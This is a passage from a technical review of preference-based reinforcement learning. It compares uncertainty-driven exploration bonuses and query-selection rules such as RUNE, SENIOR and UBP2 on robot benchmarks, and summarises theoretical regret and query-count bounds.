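Later studies that used RUNE as a baseline found less consistent gains. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested it on four Control Suite tasks. The paper's own method adds experience from a poor policy, labels it with a reward of zero, and trains the reward model on it before the first query. The table shows final returns with 95% confidence intervals.

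| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | RUNE | PEBBLE with added data | RUNE with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 263 ± 176 | 534 ± 58 | 562 ± 108 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 161 ± 62 | 490 ± 50 | 576 ± 105 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 682 ± 68 | 705 ± 102 | 617 ± 279 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 ± 229 | 364 ± 164 | 753 ± 105 | 704 ± 102 |

Without the added data, only the gain on Cheetah-run is large compared with the uncertainty. With the added data, RUNE did better than PEBBLE on two tasks and worse on two. The added data improved PEBBLE's return by 122 to 403 points, far more than the bonus did. Exploration may matter less on these tasks because the reward rises gradually with speed or posture, so a robot can improve without first doing something rare by chance, such as turning a handle.

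The evidence from robot arms is more favourable. In Ni and colleagues' Meta-World tests, RUNE's average success rate was 60%, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. RUNE did better on three tasks and equally well on one, but worse on Door Unlock (48% against 52%) and Door Lock (54% against 82%). The bonus may not explain all of these differences because, according to the listed settings, PEBBLE used entropy sampling and RUNE used disagreement sampling.

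Adding the same bonus to MRN gives a cleaner comparison, because the versions with and without the bonus both used disagreement sampling. The average success rate rose from 54% to 70%, with gains on all six tasks. The largest gain was on Window Open, from 44% to 78%. This is the best independent evidence that RUNE's bonus helps, although the decay rate was again chosen from three values.

The teachers in these experiments were all programs. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* surveys earlier experiments and lists RUNE among the methods tested without outside human users. People might find it hard to judge the unusual behaviour that a bonus encourages, and a wrong answer could mislead the robot further.

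### Exploring where the teacher's queries were

SENIOR, the method Ni and colleagues proposed, has its own exploration bonus alongside its rule for choosing queries. It compares where the gripper goes in the clips the teacher has judged with where it has been going in general. Let $f_P(\mathbf{p})$ be the estimated density of gripper position $\mathbf{p}$ in a sample of the preference data, and $f_E(\mathbf{p})$ its density in a sample of the robot's experience. The bonus is the ratio of the two, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

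$$g(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{f_P(\mathbf{p})}{f_E(\mathbf{p})}, \qquad r^{\text{int}}(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{g(\mathbf{p}) - \min g}{\max g - \min g}.$$

Suppose the densities $f_P$ and $f_E$ are 2 and 0.5 near a lock, 1 and 2 above the table, and 0.1 and 0.1 in an empty corner. The ratios $f_P/f_E$ are 4, 0.5 and 1, which rescale to bonuses of 1, 0 and 0.14. The arm therefore goes to the lock, which it seldom visits but which appears often in the queries. As it spends more time there, $f_E$ rises and the bonus falls, even without new answers.

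RUNE would probably send the arm to the corner in this example, because the reward networks were trained on the fewest answers about it. SENIOR's bonus favours positions that the queries have already covered, so it helps the robot practise useful behaviour more than discover behaviour the teacher has never seen. Ni and colleagues describe the bonus as favouring states that people prefer, but the formula uses the density of the preference data and doesn't specify whether that data includes rejected clips. If it does, a position where the robot repeatedly failed could also earn a high bonus.

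Maps of the gripper's positions on Door Lock show that, within 200,000 steps, the arm trained with SENIOR's bonus was moving mostly around the lock, while the arm trained with RUNE showed no clear concentration there. Ni and colleagues attribute this to RUNE's bonus, which favours any behaviour with an uncertain reward. Door Lock is also the task where RUNE did much worse than PEBBLE, so the maps may show RUNE at its weakest.

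Combined with MRN, the full SENIOR method reached an average success rate of 88% after 500,000 steps and 97% after a million, compared with 59% and 70% for RUNE with MRN. SENIOR's query selection accounts for part of that lead. Besides adding a bonus, its exploration scheme draws 30% of the training data from a separate buffer of recently sampled experience, and the bonus has a starting weight of 0.1, twice RUNE's. A fair test of the two bonuses would keep the query selection, the training data and the size of the bonus the same.

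Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and tested the best policy from each method's runs on a physical UR5 arm, with 20 attempts per task.

| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | RUNE with MRN | SENIOR with MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 50% | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| Door Close | 45% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Box Open | 30% | 40% | 55% | 90% |
| Box Close | 10% | 30% | 35% | 60% |

Most of these policies had succeeded at least 80% of the time in simulation, so the lower figures partly reflect how well each policy transferred to a real robot. The test provides little evidence about exploration on hardware, because all the exploration happened in simulation.

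### Planning with several kinds of uncertainty

Nabail and colleagues give the robot a way to consider places it has never visited. Their method, UBP2, learns an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, along with ensembles for the reward and the long-term return. At each step it imagines the results of many action sequences and gives each one the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

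Here $\mu^r_t$ and $\sigma^r_t$ are the mean and uncertainty of the predicted reward at imagined step $t$, and $\sigma^d_t$ is the uncertainty about the next state. The last two terms are the mean and uncertainty of the return after the final imagined step. The system adjusts the three weights $\lambda$ automatically during training.

The planner samples 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, keeps the best 64 and samples new ones near them. After six rounds, the robot takes the first action and plans again. If one plan has a total predicted reward of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the robot chooses the second plan when $\lambda_r$ is 1 and the first when it is 0.25.

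Because UBP2 estimates uncertainty for imagined states, it can lead the robot to states it has never visited, which RUNE's bonus can't. UBP2 also stops planning when the query budget runs out and switches to an ordinary learned policy, so the robot stops seeking uncertain rewards once no further answers can resolve the uncertainty.

UBP2 also chooses its queries optimistically. For each candidate pair, it adds the ensemble's mean predicted probability that the first segment wins to the standard deviation of that probability, then selects the pairs with the highest totals. The four example pairs scored earlier would get 0.50 (A), 0.83 (B), 0.94 (C) and 1.11 (D). C ranks above B even though all three networks agree on C's winner. Swapping C's two segments would reduce its score to 0.14, although the question would be the same. Nabail and colleagues intend the score to favour segments with high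 rewards, but a high probability only means one segment is better than the other, and both may be bad.

They tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with 5 to 15 runs each and budgets of 500 to 10,000 answers. Their score is the interquartile mean of the success rate, averaged over training, so faster learning raises it. UBP2 averaged 76.1, compared with 60.8 for RUNE and 62.6 for a version of UBP2 with no uncertainty bonuses or optimistic queries. The full version scored higher than RUNE on every task except Coffee Button. The 13.5-point gap between the two versions of UBP2 is a better measure of what optimism adds than the gap with RUNE, because RUNE doesn't plan with a learned model.

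The figures below, from their ablations, are the changes in average score across the ten tasks when one bonus is added. All the versions use optimistic query selection.

| Added bonus | Other two bonuses already present | Only one other bonus already present |
|---|---|---|
| Reward uncertainty | +0.6 | −2.7 with return, +3.5 with dynamics |
| Dynamics uncertainty | +6.3 | +3.0 with return, +6.6 with reward |
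| Return uncertainty | +1.8 | +4.7 with dynamics, +2.1 with reward |

Reward uncertainty contributed least, with an average gain of about half a point. Dynamics uncertainty contributed most, even though it rewards novelty regardless of the task. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' finding that disagreement about reward guides exploration better than disagreement about dynamics. But the systems differ, because a planner also needs to predict movement accurately, and the experience that a dynamics bonus produces helps it do so. Removing the reward bonus from the full system raised the score from 70.7 to 84.5 on Door Open but lowered it from 77.7 to 68.3 on Drawer Open.

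The ablations used five runs each, and the standard errors on some tasks are as high as 20 points, so changes of a few points are uncertain. Optimistic query selection seems to matter more than the reward bonus. Removing optimistic selection lowered the full system's average from 76.1 to 69.3. In separate tests on difficult arm tasks, it also did better than disagreement and entropy sampling. This is surprising given how the score treats pairs such as C, and the ablation doesn't show why it works.

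### Optimism and caution

Some methods subtract an ensemble's spread from the predicted reward instead of adding it, because a policy trained to maximise a learned reward tends to find places where the prediction is too high, and the networks often disagree there. The better choice depends on whether the teacher will answer more queries. If the reward model overrates a strange jump early in training, a robot wastes some time on it, but the teacher can see the jump and correct the error. After the last query, the robot could keep jumping indefinitely because the teacher can no longer correct the reward model.

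Nabail and colleagues tested caution at the end of training by reversing the sign of all three uncertainty terms during evaluation, so that the robot was penalised for uncertainty about reward, movement and long-term return. Scores fell from 86.2 to 51.0 on Coffee Button, from 77.7 to 30.8 on Drawer Open and from 36.4 to 6.4 on Sweep Into, but only from 89.5 to 85.9 on Faucet Open. The researchers suggest that their uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but a poor guide to risk. The test doesn't isolate caution about reward, because all three terms were reversed together. It also appears to have used the planner, while the normal evaluation used the learned policy.

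## What theory guarantees for uncertainty-driven queries and exploration

Researchers have proved theorems about several algorithms that use uncertainty to choose behaviour and queries. Unlike experiments on particular robots, these theorems cover every task that meets their assumptions. However, the proofs assume simpler rewards than neural networks produce, and the algorithms differ from PEBBLE in important ways.

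### Regret, query counts and the usual assumptions

In most of these algorithms, the robot runs two policies, $\pi_t^0$ and $\pi_t^1$, in each of $T$ episodes and may ask the teacher to compare the two resulting trajectories. If $V^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $V^*$ is the best achievable return, the cumulative regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(2V^* - V^{\pi_t^0} - V^{\pi_t^1}\big).$$

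A robot that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes, $T$. If regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, 100 times as many episodes produce ten times the regret, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. Some theorems instead bound the gap between the optimal value $V^*$ and the final policy's return, excluding losses during training. Others bound the number of queries.

The usual assumption about the reward is that it is linear, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ contains their unknown weights. The teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model. An answer reveals little when one trajectory is much better than the other, and the bounds account for this with the quantity

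$$\kappa = 2 + e^{\Delta_{\max}} + e^{-\Delta_{\max}},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in total reward. For a difference of 2, $\kappa$ is about 9.5. Two 50-step segments on the Control Suite can differ by 50, which makes $\kappa$ about $5\times10^{21}$. For an oracle teacher it is infinite. The bounds therefore show how the number of queries grows with the difficulty of a task, but they can't predict how many a real robot needs.

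### Uncertainty about a difference

With a linear reward, the teacher's answer depends only on the reward difference $\theta \cdot x$, where $x = \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_0)$ and $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features over trajectory $\tau$. If the uncertain weights $\theta$ have covariance matrix $C$, the standard deviation of this difference is $\sqrt{x^\top C x}$.

Suppose a walking robot's reward has three features, and the errors in their weights are independent.

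| | Distance (m) | Stumbles | Seconds switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Trajectory A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Trajectory B | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The total reward of each trajectory has a standard deviation of about 20, but the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of only 0.54. This is because nearly all the uncertainty is about the third weight, which cancels in the subtraction. A rule that scored each trajectory separately would rate this pair as very informative, even though no answer to the query could reveal that weight.

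The robot doesn't need to know the third weight anyway. If every episode lasts ten seconds, the third feature adds the same amount to every policy's return. More generally, if $\phi(\pi)$ is the expected feature sum under policy $\pi$, then

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\pi'} = \theta \cdot \big(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big).$$

An error in $\theta$ along a direction in which no two policies differ can't change which policy is best, so it needs no query. "No two policies" includes every policy the robot could learn, not just those it has tried, so the weight on walking matters even if the robot has only ever crawled.

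### Exploring before asking

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from questions to the teacher. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. The robot explores without any reward until it has an accurate model of how its actions change the state.
2. Using the model, the algorithm picks $N$ pairs of policies one at a time. It always takes the pair whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered.
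3. The robot runs each pair of policies, and the teacher compares all the resulting trajectories.
4. The algorithm fits $\theta$ to the answers by maximum likelihood and returns the best policy under the model.

In step 2, the score for a pair with expected feature difference $x$ is $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ starts as a multiple of the identity, and the algorithm adds $x x^\top$ to it after choosing each pair. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity and two pairs have differences of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Their squared scores are 4 and 2.25, so the algorithm chooses the first pair. The update lowers that pair's squared score to 0.8, so the algorithm chooses the second pair next. It therefore avoids near duplicates without any answers from the teacher.

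With high probability, the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best if the number of answers is on the order of

$$N = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides logarithms and the formula omits factors such as episode length. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers. The number of states doesn't appear, because the robot learns how its actions work without the teacher. Zhan and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm that learns movement and reward together, whose bound for $S$ states and $A$ actions is proportional to $S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2$. With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten features and $\kappa = 10$, the first term is $10^8$ and the second is $10^4$.

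This result supports PEBBLE's pre-training phase, and *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), whose algorithm also explores before asking for feedback, describes such pre-training as a similar approach. The poor results Christiano and colleagues got when they collected all their answers at the start do not contradict the theorem, because it requires exploration that covers every important difference between policies, and their early clips showed an untrained policy.

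The algorithm's weakness is step 2, which searches over all pairs of policies. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this search is computationally intractable even with finitely many states and actions.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, replace that search with random noise. They assume that the state transitions, as well as the reward, are linear in the known features. Each episode goes as follows:

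1. The algorithm fits an estimate $\hat\theta$ to the answers so far and draws a random $\bar\theta$ from a normal distribution centred on it, with covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$.
2. It computes a policy for the reward $\bar\theta$, adding further noise to its estimates of future return.
3. The robot runs this policy once and the previous episode's policy once.
4. The algorithm asks the teacher to compare the two trajectories only if $\mathbb{E}\,|x \cdot (\theta - \theta')| > \epsilon$, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two independent draws from the distribution in step 1.

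The noise is largest in directions the answers haven't covered, so the robot sometimes acts as if untested behaviour were valuable. For normal distributions, the expected disagreement in step 4 is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the reward difference. The expected disagreement for the two walking trajectories above is 0.61, so the algorithm would ask about them at $\epsilon = 0.5$ but not at $\epsilon = 0.7$. PEBBLE has no such threshold and uses its full quota of queries in every session.

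If $H$ is the episode length, $B$ limits the size of $\theta$ and $\gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2}$, the bounds are

$$R_T = \tilde{O}\big(\epsilon T\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{T}\,d^3H^{5/2}\gamma + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3\big), \qquad \text{queries} = \tilde{O}\big(d^4\gamma^4/\epsilon^2\big).$$

Setting $\epsilon = T^{-b}$, with $b$ between 0 and 1/2, gives a regret of order $T^{1-b}$ and a query count of order $T^{2b}$. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring every factor except $T$:

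| $b$ | Threshold $\epsilon$ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

A lower bound from earlier work shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. A robot may have to ask about nearly every episode to reduce regret to $\sqrt{T}$, regardless of how it chooses its queries. The omitted factors are also very large. With ten features, the last term of the regret bound includes a factor of about 300 million, even before accounting for episode length.

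Step 4 measures disagreement in reward differences instead of preference probabilities, so it doesn't favor near ties as disagreement sampling does. Estimated differences of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 get the same score as differences of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A deep system could use the same score only if its networks' rewards had comparable scales.

Wu and Sun also recommend comparing trajectories from a new policy with those from an older one, because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as it converges. *DAPPER* pairs its clips similarly.

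For nonlinear rewards, Wu and Sun analyse a second algorithm that draws rewards and transition models from exact Bayesian posteriors. It achieves the same trade-off in $T$. Bootstrapping, which they mention as a practical substitute for the posteriors, would resemble the ensemble of Christiano and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Finding the best policy from recorded and new answers

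*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that starts with recorded comparisons and can then ask for more. Only the final policy matters, so the robot can explore freely. The paper's algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), uses this data to form a prior over the reward weights and the movement model. In each episode it draws two complete models at random, computes the best policy for each and runs both policies. It then asks which trajectory is better and updates the posterior. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a similar loop.

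PSPL has no separate score for queries. Both policies are best under some plausible model, so their trajectories differ mainly in ways that could affect the final choice. The authors assume finitely many states and actions, a linear reward and a Bradley-Terry rater. Two parameters describe the rater's competence: how consistently they choose the trajectory they consider better, and how well they know the true reward. After $K$ new episodes, the expected gap between the final policy and the best one is at most about

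$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\, S^2 A H^3}{K}}\right),$$

where $\delta_2$ bounds the chance that a policy built from the recordings alone is poor. Four times as many episodes halve the bound.

The treatment of the recordings looks too optimistic. The formula for $\delta_2$ depends on the number of comparisons and how often the rater errs, but not on which states the comparisons show, even though Agnihotri and colleagues remark that poor coverage should weaken the guarantee. With an error term of 0.1, 20 recorded comparisons give a $\delta_2$ of about 0.026, which cuts the bound to a sixth of its value at $\delta_2 = 1$, however many states the robot has.

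Exact posteriors are impractical here too, so the tested version refits two models in every episode. Each fit keeps each new answer with probability 0.75 and each recorded one with probability 0.6, and adds noise to the prior. This amounts to redrawing a two-member ensemble every episode. The algorithm had lower regret than two earlier methods on two small control problems, though one of those methods received no recorded data.

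Yang and colleagues prove a related result for their rule of querying disagreements about return. The version they analyse keeps only policies that might still be best and picks the pair whose relative value is most uncertain. Their bound on the final policy's loss is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the number of recordings grows and another that shrinks as the number of queries grows. More queries can't make up for recordings that are too few or cover too little.

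### Where deep systems depart from the proofs

Three networks approximate a posterior poorly even when the reward is linear. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) studies one-step problems with numerical rewards that are linear in $d$ features. In each round, the learner picks an ensemble member at random and takes the action that member rates highest. An ensemble of order $d \log n$ members matches the known regret bound for exact posterior sampling over $n$ rounds. With $d/2$ members or fewer, there are problems on which, with probability at least one half, the regret after $n$ rounds is at least $n/4$ for every $n$.

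Three random starting vectors span at most three dimensions. In the proof's example, each action points in the same direction as the chosen member's weights, so the data stay within those dimensions and no member learns about the rest. This is why three members can fail once there are six features. A deep network has no obvious equivalent of $d$, and its data don't come only from such actions, so the result is a warning about small ensembles but doesn't set a minimum size for PEBBLE.

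Random choices can partly compensate for an inaccurate posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) shows that a constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to $T$, and that occasional uniformly random actions restore slower growth with about $\log T$ models. The result is about actions, not queries, but it suggests that mixing some random queries into each session would be a sensible precaution.

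RUNE's bonus also differs from the confidence bounds in these proofs. It adds up the standard deviations of the reward at each step, and their sum can be far larger than the standard deviation of the total reward. For example, a robot might raise a leg by one unit and then lower it by one unit. If the reward's weight on changes in height has a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviations for the two steps add up to 4, but the total reward is certain because the two changes cancel. The weight on RUNE's bonus also decays over time, whereas the multiplier in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' analysis grows slowly, and uncertainty there falls only when answers arrive. Nabail and colleagues do prove a regret bound for planning with bonuses for uncertainty about rewards and movement.

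None of the three main algorithms ranks pairs from a replay buffer and sends the top $k$ to the teacher. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues come closest. Their robot collects a batch of new trajectory pairs, and the algorithm then chooses queries that maximise

$$\log\det\Big(V + \sum_{x} x x^\top\Big),$$

where $V$ summarises the earlier queries. This criterion, called D-optimal design, measures how much the queries narrow down the weights. The algorithm picks one pair at a time and updates $V$ after each, which guarantees at least 63% of the largest possible gain. Top-$k$ selection lacks this safeguard against near duplicates. The theorem gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, up to logarithms, with only about $d \log T$ feedback sessions. Retraining once per session, as PEBBLE does, therefore need not cost much.

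In a pole-balancing test with ten runs and a program as the teacher, this selection reached the best performance with far fewer queries than asking about every pair. The researchers didn't compare it with a random subset of the same size. D-optimal design also chooses queries without using the answers to earlier ones. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which used comparisons of language-model replies, D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but caught up with the paper's own method, which combines the two criteria.

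### Uniform sampling

A regret bound for a selective algorithm doesn't imply that random queries do worse. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove a negative result about random queries in the setting of choosing prompts for a language model. Their example has $N$ prompts, each with two possible replies. The difference between the replies' features is $(1, 0)$ for all but one prompt, and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the last. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first reply is better by $\alpha/2$ for every prompt.

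A learner that samples $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, will probably miss the unusual one. It then estimates the weights as $(\alpha, 0)$ and picks the wrong reply for that prompt. With $N = 10{,}000$ prompts and $T = 100$ queries, this happens at least 98% of the time and loses about 9.2 units of reward. The loss of Das and colleagues' active method shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

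The result depends on measuring the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is about 0.0009. Researchers usually judge robots by average return, so a rare situation matters only if good behaviour depends on it, as opening a door depends on grasping the handle.

A simple calculation suggests that random queries should be nearly as good as selected ones when most pairs are informative. If a share $p$ of random pairs carries information about some important weight, $n$ random queries include about $pn$ useful ones, and the error in that weight shrinks as $1/\sqrt{pn}$. Asking only about useful pairs would give an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Both errors shrink at the same rate in $n$, but random sampling needs $1/p$ times as many answers to reach the same error. That is twice as many if half the pairs are useful and 1,000 times as many if one in 1,000 is. When several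 weights matter and the buffer already covers them evenly, selection has little to improve. The proofs for the three main algorithms don't determine $p$ for a robot's replay buffer, so it has to be estimated from experiments.
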